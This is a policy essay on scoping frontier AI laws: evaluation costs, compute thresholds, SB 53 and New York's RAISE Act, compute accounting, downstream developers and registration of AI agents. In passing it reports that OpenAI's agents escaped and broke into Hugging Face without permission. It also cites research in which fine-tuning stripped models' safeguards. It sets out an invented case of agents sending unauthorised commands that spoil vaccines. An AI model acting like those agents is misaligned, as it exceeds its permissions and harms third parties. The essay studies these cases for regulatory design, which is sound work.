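Most AI testing is much cheaper than a laboratory trial. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine benchmarks. But agents' results vary between runs. On one benchmark, a 60% success rate on a single run fell to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Running each combination eight times would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 a model.

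Tests for dangerous abilities can cost more because they need many long attempts. At $15 per million tokens, the article's price for input to Claude Opus 4.1, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs $1,500 before discounts. Showing that a model succeeds less than 2% of the time takes 149 attempts, which would cost about $224,000 and cover only one simulated network. The choice of scaffolding can also change the cost greatly, and one comparison of agent setups found a 33-fold difference on identical tasks.

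Testing a model's capabilities is a small expense for a company that has spent $70 million on a training run, but a university or public agency that wants to check the company's results would find it harder to afford. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk from May 2025, estimated that thorough, timely testing of new reasoning models might cost millions of dollars a year. The talk also noted that a given ability gets much cheaper to use once a leading model has it, so an attacker may soon be able to afford an ability that only a well-funded tester could afford at first.

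Testers can save money by running cheap tests on every model and expensive ones only on the best performers. On older benchmarks made up of single questions, researchers could cut computing 100- to 200-fold and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agents, the reduction so far is only 2- to 3.5-fold, because each task is a long session that testers can't easily shorten.

### Testing everyone, or filtering first

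A regulator could save much more by using training compute to decide which models to test. The loss in safety depends on how often the compute filter and the test are wrong, as invented figures help show.

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and 5 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 20 models, including 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. A capability test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

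If the regulator tests all 100 models, it catches 4.5 dangerous ones on average (90% of 5) and wrongly flags 9.5 harmless ones (10% of 95). About two-thirds of the models it flags are harmless, even though the test is fairly good, because harmless models are much more common. If the regulator tests only the 20 models above the threshold, it catches 3.6 dangerous ones on average (90% of 4) and wrongly flags 1.6 harmless ones (10% of 16).

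| Design | Models tested | Dangerous models caught, out of 5 | Harmless models wrongly flagged, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Test every model | 100 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Compute threshold, then test | 20 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Compute threshold plus five chosen models, then test | 25 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

Using the threshold alone catches slightly more dangerous models than adding a test, because the test sometimes clears a dangerous model. But the test also exempts 14.4 of the 16 harmless models from the heavier duties. The test is hardly worth running if those duties take little effort, such as sending a regulator a short notice, but it is probably worth running if they include restrictions on who can use the model.

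Testing all 100 models would catch 0.9 more dangerous ones than testing 20. At $224,000 a test, the 80 extra tests would cost about $18 million, or roughly $20 million for each extra dangerous model caught. That is worth it if an undetected dangerous model has more than about a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. This calculation leaves out the 7.9 additional companies that would be restricted unnecessarily.

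The last row of the table shows the result if the regulator can also pick five models from below the threshold, much as the EU can designate models, and the missed dangerous one is among them. This approach catches as many dangerous models as testing every model, with a quarter of the tests. Assuming the regulator picks the right model is generous, since the regulator would have to know where to look, but a cheap general benchmark would often identify a strong small model like Wren.

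In this example, the number of dangerous models caught depends more on the threshold that selects models for testing than on the test itself. A perfect test would raise the number caught only from 3.6 to 4. If the threshold were too close to the largest training runs, as it might have been for GPT-5, it could select only 2 of the 5 dangerous models. The regulator would then catch 1.8 with the same test and 2 with a perfect one.

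### Could tests be the main trigger?

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) think tests should never decide which models a law covers. They make this case in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, as part of a plan for halting large training runs worldwide. One of them works at PauseAI, which campaigns for such a halt. Aviation engineers can calculate risk from historical data and known kinds of failure, they argue, but advanced AI may fail in ways that nobody has thought of, and a test for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers its designers had in mind.

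One proposal would use compute as the trigger because it is objective and regulators can act on it before a dangerous model exists. When a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models had needed, an expert panel would lower the compute threshold, adding a large safety margin because tests are imprecise.

The breach of Hugging Face in July somewhat supports their argument, because OpenAI's hacking test was not meant to measure whether the models would escape and attack another company. Any test-based trigger will come too late for a danger that testers have not imagined.

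But a compute threshold doesn't detect unknown dangers either. It applies caution to the models with the largest training runs, in the hope that these are the ones with unknown dangers. The proposal to adjust the threshold also relies on test results, so mistakes in testing would still affect which models the law covers, though less directly.

Their objection applies most strongly to a rule that exempts any model that passes a fixed list of tests, and much less to a rule that uses tests to add duties or remove particular ones. A regulator could keep basic duties such as incident reporting and model security for every model above the compute threshold, and lift the restrictions on hacking only if the developer shows that its model hacks poorly.

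Better methods can also reduce some of the errors. AISI recommends reporting a *capability curve*, which shows a model's score at several token budgets, instead of a single score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the regulator knows the test has underestimated the model's capability. AISI is working to define the smallest budget at which a model's results stop improving. A regulator could then require tests to use that budget. For tasks that no tester can afford to run to that point, AISI hopes to predict the result from cheaper attempts.

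A statute can deal with the remaining uncertainty by stating how to treat an unclear result. Suppose the law treats Alder as above the 50% line unless the whole 95% interval is below it. To count as below the line, Alder could succeed at most once in 10 attempts, or nine times in 30. The developer would have a reason to pay for more attempts, because an unclear result would count against it. It would also have a reason to make each attempt as weak as possible, so the regulator would have to fix the token budget and scaffolding or have someone else run the test.

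## Can a company know in advance whether a rule covers it?

A developer that wants to train a model in February and sell it in July has to hire lawyers, testers and security staff before it knows how capable the model will be. How well it can plan depends on whether the law sets a numerical threshold in advance or leaves it to be judged later whether the model is covered.

### Rules and standards

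Legal scholars call this the difference between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by whether a law gets its content before or after people act. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a *rule*. A law against driving too fast is a *standard*, because a judge decides afterward whether 60 was too fast on a wet road.

A rule such as a speed limit takes more work to write than a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed," because someone must choose the number in advance. The standard takes more work to use, because each driver has to predict what a judge will think and each judge has to work out the answer again. Kaplow argued that rules therefore make more sense when the same question will come up many times, since the legislature has to answer it only once.

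Every AI developer has to ask whether a frontier law covers it, but only the few it covers have to work out what adequate risk management means. Kaplow's reasoning therefore favors a precise rule for who is covered and a more general standard for what they must do, which is roughly how California wrote SB 53. Its coverage thresholds are 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Its duties use words such as "material" and "extensively", which are defined in each company's framework or, eventually, by a court.

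A capability trigger can be a rule or a standard. If a regulator publishes the tasks, the token budget and the passing score, the trigger is a rule, though a complicated one. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models is a standard, and the presumption at 10^25 operations adds a rule that makes it easier to use. The NSA's classified threshold may be precise, but a developer that can't see it can't use it to tell in advance whether it is covered.

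A rule that lets companies know in advance whether it covers them will be wrong in some cases. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) concede that a speed limit of 65 is no less arbitrary than one of 66, but point out that governments set speed limits anyway. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, but the comments, which they sent to the group drafting the California Report, give their own views. They consider compute thresholds clearer than the alternatives because a developer's total compute is usually so far above or below the threshold that the exact count doesn't matter.

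### One company's calendar

Suppose a company called Marlin earned $700 million last year and plans a training run of 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The table follows it through a year in which every kind of rule applies.

| Month | Event | Rule it meets | What Marlin could plan beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Approves the training run | Compute threshold | Staff, security and paperwork for the whole year |
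| June | Finishes testing the model | Capability trigger | The date and cost of the tests, but not the result |
| September | Turns the model into a tool that ranks job applicants | System-level duty based on purpose | Everything for its own product, little for its customers' products |
| December | An agent running on the model breaks into another company and wipes its files | Harm-based trigger | Logs, insurance and a plan for shutting the agent down |

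The compute threshold gives Marlin the most notice. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so Marlin also knows in January that it will be a large frontier developer.

A company's status can change with its plans, though. If Marlin had budgeted for 9 × 10^25 operations and decided in April to add 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, it would become a frontier developer on the day of that decision, because the act covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute. The public report would not be due until release, but the duty to publish a framework has no grace period. A takeover can also change a company's status. The revenue test counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a start-up with a frontier model and $40 million in revenue could become a large frontier developer when a much bigger firm buys it.

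Under a capability trigger, Marlin has spent its whole training budget before it learns whether the rule covers its model, and even a finished test can leave doubt if the model is close to the threshold. If the required safeguards take three months to build, a July launch moves to September. Marlin could start building them in March, guided by tests of saved checkpoints, but it might pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

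The duties on the hiring tool come late in the year only because Marlin builds the tool late. The EU publishes its list of high-risk purposes, so the company could have checked it in January. Marlin gets much less warning when its customers build hiring tools on its model, because they can do so without telling it. In that case most of the duties fall on the customer, which knows what it is building.

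A company can't know in advance whether a rule triggered by harm will cover it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and California sued in November under general laws that contain no threshold a company could check. Marlin can know in advance that one defense is unavailable. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously (Curl, 2025, *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*).

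The certainty of a compute threshold also helps companies that want to avoid being covered. A company planning a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations knows in advance that SB 53 won't apply, and it can choose that size for that reason. To stay below a capability trigger, it would have to keep its model weak, which is a much greater sacrifice.

### What counts as training compute?

A compute threshold gives a company less certainty than Marlin's case in January suggests, because developers use compute for more than the final training run. They also train versions they discard, use models to write synthetic training text, and train large *teacher* models only to distill them into smaller *student* models.

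Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all of this. They warn that a narrow count encourages developers to move work into whatever the rule leaves out. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model but did not include the cost of training the stronger model V3 had learned from. They also criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for guidelines that would leave out discarded versions.

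One proposed exemption would let a developer exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, from the compute count so that the rule doesn't discourage it. The developer would have to show that the work did not also make the model more capable.

SB 53's list of what its count "shall include" does not mention teacher models or discarded versions. The table applies both methods to an invented developer, in units of 10^25 operations:

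| Use of computing | Amount | SB 53, read narrowly | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 5 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Counts | Counts |
| Teaching the model to refuse criminal requests | 0.1 | Counts | Exempt |
| Discarded versions | 2 | Does not count | Counts |
| Writing artificial training text | 0.4 | Does not count | Counts |
| Teacher model | 7 | Does not count | Counts |
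| Total | | 6.6 | 15.9 |

The developer is well below the threshold of 10 on the narrow reading and well above it on the wide one. The word "include" doesn't mean the list is complete, so the state could argue for a count closer to the wide one, and the developer could not be sure in January which reading a court would accept.

Most cases are clear because a model's training compute differs from the threshold by an order of magnitude or more, as Arnold and Bernardo expect. A model trained with 10^24 operations, for example, is exempt under any counting method. But some models are close enough to the American threshold for the method to matter. By Epoch AI's figures, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used up to about 6 × 10^25 operations, and a method that more than doubled the count would put a model of that size above the threshold.

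Casper and colleagues would require an itemized report that gives reasons for each estimate and exemption, so that an auditor could check the count. They accept that some gray areas would remain, such as basic research that a company later uses in several models.

That gray area may soon matter more. In November, Governor Newsom's experts proposed a limit on automated AI research, which would be a cap on computing power, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. If legislators adopt it, the state will have to decide, for instance, whether an agent that fixes an error in training software is doing AI research.

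### Does a student inherit its teacher's compute?

Under the narrow reading of SB 53, the compute used to train a teacher model does not count toward the total for a model distilled from it. Curl, who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology policy, warns that a developer could bypass the law by training a large teacher model and releasing only the distilled one.

A company that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, even if it never releases the teacher. It would still have its usual duties for the teacher, but it would not have to publish a report on the student, the model people actually use. If the teacher also stays below the threshold, as in the table, the company has no duties.

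Counting the teacher's compute works best when one company trains both models. If another company owns the teacher, the student's developer may be unable to find out how many operations went into training it. The developer would even have to estimate the operations behind the answers it buys from the teacher based on their price, a method Casper and colleagues would allow.

Freely downloadable models raise the same problem. Curl thinks a company that fine-tunes one has to add the original developer's compute to its own. He gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, but it could not check, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

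The act probably doesn't cover Airbnb. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute, and customizing a downloaded model takes a tiny fraction of that. But the act also counts the original training run when it measures the model's compute, so a court could agree with Curl that Airbnb is covered.

Casper and colleagues would not count the compute used to train models that a developer downloads for free, partly because it is hard to trace and partly because anyone can already use those models. They would still count the compute used to train the developer's own releases from about the past six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained model, download it again and restart its count at zero.

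Their exemption protects Airbnb, but Curl worries that it also exempts companies that build advanced AI products on open models, such as the coding company Cursor. He suggests counting everything and then covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. This would probably exclude Airbnb and include Google, but "substantial" is a standard, so companies in between would lose the certainty that a numerical threshold was supposed to give them.

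### "Discover" and "deploy"

A January 2026 guide on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal advice, recommends that company lawyers write their own definitions of key terms that SB 53 leaves undefined. Its example is "discover", because the deadlines for reporting an incident start when a company discovers it.

The act leaves room for argument about how sure a company must be, and it doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer might see strange log entries a week before the safety team identifies an incident. If the engineer's knowledge counts, the 15 days end a week earlier than the safety team thinks. A written protocol helps staff act consistently, but the attorney general doesn't have to accept it.

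The guide also advises companies to identify every use that may count as "deployment". The act defines the term as making a model available to a third party, but it has an exception, which is difficult to apply, for cases where the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

Suppose Marlin gives its model to 20 banks in June, a month before the public launch. The banks use it for real work, pay a reduced price and send comments every week. Marlin can wait until July to publish its report and risk summaries if the main purpose is evaluation, but must publish them by the day the banks get access if the main purpose is early sales. The act also doesn't specify whether a parent company is a third party. If it isn't, a laboratory could supply its model to a whole corporate group before publishing any report.

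Curl wanted officials to settle such questions before the laws took effect, to avoid years of lawsuits and conflicting rulings. SB 53 took effect about three weeks after his article appeared. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general write rules on the definitions that decide whom the act covers, but the final version dropped that power. The attorney general could still publish guidance. Without guidance, companies will probably learn what "discover" means only when the state sues one of them.

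### Who can change the threshold?

The European Commission can change the EU's figure itself. Maldonado points to Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission amend the thresholds by *delegated act*, a regulation it adopts under a power in an existing law. The article mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change.

California's Department of Technology can only advise, and any change to the definitions needs a vote of the Legislature. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Curl writes that the department can update the definition, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its role as offering guidance.

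The department must also follow criteria that favor the current trigger, training compute. It must aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training or release whether the law covers it. A capability trigger does badly on the last of these and often on the others. But the department must also make sure the law applies to models at the frontier of AI development, and a distilled model can be close to the frontier with training compute far below the threshold.

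An October 2025 Carnegie Endowment article gave DeepSeek's latest models as an example of risky models that the threshold misses. US government tests had found them far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their restrictions, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a reason to look at them, but a model that is easy to hijack poses a catastrophic risk only if it is also capable of causing a catastrophe.

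In New York, the amended RAISE Act gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That power does not usually extend to changing an act's definitions, so a new compute threshold would probably need a legislative vote there too.

Arnold and Bernardo think updating the definition of covered models is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because a fixed definition will by default come to cover the wrong models. They warn that provisions for updating tend to be dropped from bills, and cite the final draft of SB 1047 as an example. However, the California Legislature's summary of that bill describes yearly regulations to update which models it covered. If the summary is right, the bill Newsom vetoed had a stronger updating power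 than the one he signed.

They also explain why legislators hesitate. Companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend a law about extreme risks to ordinary chatbots, and state agencies may lack the expertise. They propose reviews on a fixed schedule, advance notice, a well-staffed agency, and a *purpose clause* that limits what an update can do. Such a clause might let the agency add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. A company could then predict the direction of a change, though not the exact number.

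They would also pair compute with capability tests and let developers apply for exemptions, for example after a model has been in use for months without contributing to the risk in question. Such an exemption makes the law more accurate but does little to help a company plan, since it comes after release.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, treats which companies the law should cover as one of the choices that will shape California's approach for years. It warns that officials may entrench a bad policy if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait for better evidence, a dilemma that applies to thresholds as much as to duties. The report supports SB 53 as a way of collecting that evidence. But the evidence will come mostly from companies above the threshold, so it will help the state more in deciding which models to exempt than which to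 add.

Frequent updates also make it harder for a company to predict whether a rule will cover it. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds every three or six months. If a regulator changed the threshold every quarter, a four-month training run would start under one threshold and end under another. A legislature could avoid this by applying each new threshold only to runs that begin after a set date.

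### New York's switch to California's wording

New York dropped its own definition of a frontier model when it amended the RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments, which she had negotiated with the legislature, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The original act covered models that passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, and models distilled from them for more than $5 million in compute, as a client alert on JD Supra explains. Its duties applied only to "large developers", which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

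The amendments removed the cost floor and the clause on distillation, and defined large developers by revenue, as California does. The table shows the effect on some hypothetical developers. It uses Heim and Koessler's estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

| Developer | Original RAISE Act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $140 million; has $40 million in revenue | Full duties | Lighter duties |
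| The same developer distills that model for $6 million | Covers the new model too | Does not cover the new model |
| Trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $84 million; has $700 million in revenue | No duties | Full duties |
| Start-up distills another company's frontier model for $6 million, its only large expense | No duties | No duties |

Dropping the cost floor widened the law, because the floor was an extra condition that would have exempted more models every year as computing became cheaper. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen to $35 million, a developer could have trained a model with 2.8 × 10^26 operations and still been outside the act.

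Dropping the clause on distillation narrowed New York's law only for companies that had already spent heavily on frontier models. It removed coverage of their distilled models, which include many of the most widely used products. The start-up in the last row was already exempt because it had not spent $100 million.

Hochul objected, in a memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The clause on distillation was open to that objection because a company that distilled someone else's model needed to know whether that model had passed both the compute and the cost thresholds, and its developer might not have disclosed this. New York could have kept the clause only for companies that distill their own models, since they have the figures.

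California, New York and Illinois now use the same compute threshold, so a developer can count its training operations once to learn whether it meets the threshold in all three. Morrison Foerster expects this to make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. All three states also now miss the same models, those trained with less compute than the threshold.

The definitions in California, New York and Illinois will match only until one state changes its own. If California's Legislature followed a recommendation to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, a company with a model at 7 × 10^25 would have to report to California, but not to New York or Illinois until those states amended their laws too.

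## Who would have to comply?

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois put duties on the company that trained the model, but other organizations also affect how safe the finished system is. When a hospital runs an AI agent on its computer network, a developer trained the model, an integrator gave it tools, the hospital chose its password, and a cloud provider may own the machines it runs on. A legislature could put duties on any of them.

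### What each company knows and controls

| Company | What it knows | What it controls | What it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, test results and known weaknesses of the model | Training, refusals and, unless it publishes the weights, access | At the largest companies, safety staff and expensive tests |
| Integrator | The tools, the instructions and the intended customers | Scaffolding, filters and logs | Anything from one person's spare time to a multinational's budget |
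| Deployer | The setting, and what a mistake would damage | Passwords, permissions and human approval | Often little AI expertise, even at a large organization |
| Cloud provider | Who rents the machines, and how much computing they use | Whether the customer can go on renting them | Record-keeping for many customers |

A hospital that deploys an AI agent knows that the agent's password opens the drug records, and it can change that password in a minute. The developer may not even know that the hospital is a customer. But if training has left the model inclined to deceive people, the hospital has almost no way to find out, and only the developer can correct it at the source. Deployers are therefore better suited to duties about permissions, and developers to duties about what a model learned in training.

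The cloud provider can check some of what the others report. *Beyond Training* describes proposals to make cloud companies verify the identity of customers who train advanced models, as banks verify theirs. That is practical for training because these customers are usually large and rent thousands of chips for weeks. Once a model is in use, the provider handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software, and can learn their purpose only by reading them. Cloud providers also can't check companies that run models on their own hardware.

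### Regulating the company

California's law covers a company because of a model it trained. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes an *entity-based rule*, under which a developer would have duties because of its size or spending, whatever models it has. The paper's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could also count only spending on computing, or combine the two measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

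Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with drug companies and banks. A drug company's later actions don't usually make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous, so American law regulates drugs one by one. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so the law largely regulates banks as institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a flaw in one model can spread when the company uses it to train other models or to guard its network.

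They also describe a danger that tests of single models can miss. A company might have one model that can work alone for days but has no secret information about pathogens, and a much weaker model that has such information. The risk arises when the capable model can get that information from the weaker one. A rule about models would also not cover a spy who steals the company's training methods, or an employee who sabotages its safety systems.

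An entity-based rule also gives companies less reason to avoid testing, because it already covers them whatever the results are. If a dangerous test result is what brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test.

There would also be no need to decide when a changed model becomes a new one, because covered companies would report major new abilities at regular intervals, and between those dates whenever they made a decision likely to add a lot of ability or risk. The developer of Alder, the hypothetical chat assistant that gained internet access six months after release, would have had to file a report regardless of how its own framework defined a modification.

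A company might try to avoid regulation by spreading its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have tests for companies under common control, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such an attempt would be obvious. They are probably right, and California's law already counts affiliates' revenue together.

Small firms with capable systems are a harder problem. The developer of Wren, the hypothetical distilled model, might spend only $20 million a year and have a model that hacks as well as last year's best, so a $1 billion trigger would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. Another entity-based rule could work if only a manageable number of firms had such systems. If too many did, Ball and Ramakrishnan consider limits on possessing powerful models, which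 would threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task for now is to help the public and officials understand the risks at the frontier, and for that it makes sense to question the companies that get there first. But like a compute threshold, their rule would miss some of those who can do serious damage.

### What the $500 million line does

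California, New York and Illinois apply their $500 million revenue threshold only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the state's bill to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The threshold later rose to $500 million, one of a series of changes made to meet opponents' concerns, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). A developer with $300 million in revenue would therefore have moved from the heavier duties to the lighter ones before the bill passed.

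Besides the framework, the risk summaries and the filings on internal use, a company above the threshold must set up an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, and give those who use it monthly updates on the investigation.

The law sets a company's duties by its total revenue in the previous calendar year, which can produce odd results. A laboratory whose revenue grows from $300 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027 would keep the lighter duties until January 2028. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales would have the full duties from the day it started training its first frontier model.

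The best argument for the revenue line is that smaller companies can less easily afford to comply. If the full duties cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line and 5% for a start-up with revenue of $40 million. But a start-up that can train a frontier model has spent tens of millions of dollars or more on computing, usually with investors' money, so its revenue understates what it can pay. Annual spending on AI, the measure that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer, would be a better guide to what it can afford.

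### Companies that build on other firms' models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term *downstream developer* for anyone who modifies another company's model, whether by fine-tuning it or building scaffolding around it. A company that uses the model unchanged doesn't count.

A great many people and organizations modify existing AI models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

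Downstream developers can make a model more dangerous, sometimes without meaning to. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. In another study, researchers used OpenAI's paid service to secretly train GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions. A downstream developer often can't tell that it has damaged a safeguard, because it knows little about how the original developer built it. The original developer also can't predict every modification.

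Williams and colleagues propose that governments start with voluntary guidance for both the original, or upstream, developers and those who modify their models. In their view, any later law on upstream developers should require them to prepare for modifications. Those developers could test how fine-tuning changes the model, leave a safety margin, vet customers, watch for attempts to train the model on weapons data, and block or check any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training compute.

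They put these steps first because upstream developers are few and well funded, while thousands of small firms would struggle to comply and regulators would struggle to check them. Williams and colleagues also found verified cases of damage from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they note that it is hard to prove what caused the damage.

Duties on upstream developers have limits. Developers can't monitor or vet the people who use a model once they have published its weights. If they fear liability, they may forbid useful modifications, and a company barred from risky fine-tuning could set up a subsidiary to do it.

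If harm continued, Williams and colleagues would add duties for a small group of downstream developers. The duties would apply only to companies that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly changed its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think their changes could create an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register and show that the risk had not risen or that they had it under control.

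The case for waiting to impose duties is strong for a firm that adapts a model to read medical notes. It is much weaker for someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from a frontier model, because that person knows exactly what has changed, and a duty on them would not affect the thousands of ordinary firms that adapt models.

### One service, four companies

Firm D, an invented company with $30 million in revenue, sells a research service. Its planning agent runs on a model that firm A trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Firm A spends several billion dollars a year on AI. Another agent reads documents using an open-weight model that firm B trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and firm D fine-tuned on engineering manuals. For facts from the live internet, the planning agent uses agents from firm C, which has never trained a large model and doesn't disclose whose model it uses.

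An insurer asks the service how reliable the refrigeration controllers in vaccine warehouses are. The agent built on B's model finds a maintenance command in an old manual. The planner, built on A's model, decides that the report should state whether the command still works, and asks C's agents to check. They send the command to three warehouses, where it shuts down the refrigeration and $30 million worth of vaccine spoils.

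Taken separately, each step looks like ordinary work.

| Rule | Who has a duty | What that company could know | What falls to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^26 | A must publish its framework and reports | How its model behaves in its own tests | Any check on B, C or D |
| European threshold of 10^25 | A and B must assess systemic risks | Their own models, though B can't see what D did with the download | Testing the three together |
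| Capability trigger for models | A and B, if every developer must test | How each model scores with the tools that testers attach | Testing the three together |
| System-level duty based on purpose | D for its service and C for its agents, if the law lists this use | D knows what its planner asked for, and C knows which commands its agents sent | Probably everything in the EU and Colorado, where the listed uses don't include this one |
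| Incident reports under the state laws | Nobody, since no one was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion | C has a record of the commands | Telling the state |
| Entity-based rule at $1 billion | A must report on its own activities | Its models and its safety practices | The conduct of C and D |
| Downstream duties as Williams and colleagues sketch them | Nobody under the American threshold, since B's model is below it and D left A's safeguards alone | D knew which agents it had connected | The connection itself |

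The warehouses would trace the commands to C. C would say it carried out a customer's request, D would say A's model chose the test, and A would say its terms of use forbid this. Even if the loss had passed $1 billion, A could argue that its model did not materially contribute to it. A court could eventually divide the loss among them, but none of the rules in the table would clearly have required anyone to prevent it.

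D was the only company that knew all these agents were working together. It could have required a person's approval before any agent sent a command to somebody else's equipment, without understanding A's training methods. C could have refused to send such commands without the owner's permission. These are the easiest precautions in the example, and the two companies that could have taken them are the ones that gave the agents the power to act. D still couldn't have tested C's agents properly, because C could replace the model behind them at any time.

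### Abilities spread across a network

D's service is a small example of what Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect on a much larger scale. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) discusses how *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear. Most safety research assumes that one company will build it as a single system. The paper's "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general ability could instead arise from many narrower agents that pass work to one another.

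In their example, a group of AI agents produces a financial report. One agent plans the work, another searches for news and company filings, another extracts figures from them, and another writes code to analyze trends. No member could produce the report alone. They expect such groups to spread because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks, and because shared technical standards already let agents from different companies find and hire one another.

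If a group of AI agents can do things that none of its members can do alone, every agent could pass its own test while the group had an ability that no regulator had measured. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. A compute threshold would also miss the group's ability, because the group has no training run of its own.

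Tomašev and colleagues hypothesize that weak agents could one day add up to a strong one. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate without permission, but those agents came from one company and ran on some of the most capable models in the world, so the attack didn't confirm the hypothesis.

To detect a patchwork, they suggest looking for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together. Somebody would need to see the traffic between agents from many companies, which no regulator now does. They propose that agents trade inside a controlled market, where operators log every action and can halt activity if it grows suspiciously fast. They admit that agents are useful largely because agents can act outside such a market.

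One proposed model for liability is corporate law, which holds a company responsible as a single body instead of dividing the blame among its employees. That would suit a group of agents belonging to one firm. A, B, C and D have no common owner, so a legislature would have to choose who is liable for the group. D is the natural choice because it assembled the group and sold the result.

### Registering agents

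Someone harmed by an AI agent has to find out whom to sue. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that governments register AI agents much as they register companies. Each agent would have a lasting public identity linked to a person or business responsible for it, with an address for legal papers. Businesses that deal with agents would have to check the registration, as employers check that a new worker may legally work. If an agent broke the rules, the government could revoke its registration, and businesses would have to stop dealing with it.

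Tomašev and colleagues want a similar link between each agent and its legal owner, and they want it to cover any agents that agent creates. Otherwise, an owner could escape by having a registered agent launch an unregistered one.

In the warehouse case, the registry would have identified C at once, and C's records would have led to D. The registry wouldn't have saved the vaccine, because a registered agent can send the wrong command as easily as an unregistered one, and old refrigeration controllers don't check where commands come from. But the threat of losing its registration would give C a reason to limit what its agents do.

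Hadfield leaves open who should pay. A legislature could make the user or the developer strictly liable, without proof of carelessness. Agents might also become legal persons that can sue and be sued, as companies can, but they would need assets or insurance to pay for the damage they cause. For D's service, a law that made the user strictly liable would have to define "user", because D, C and the insurer all used agents.

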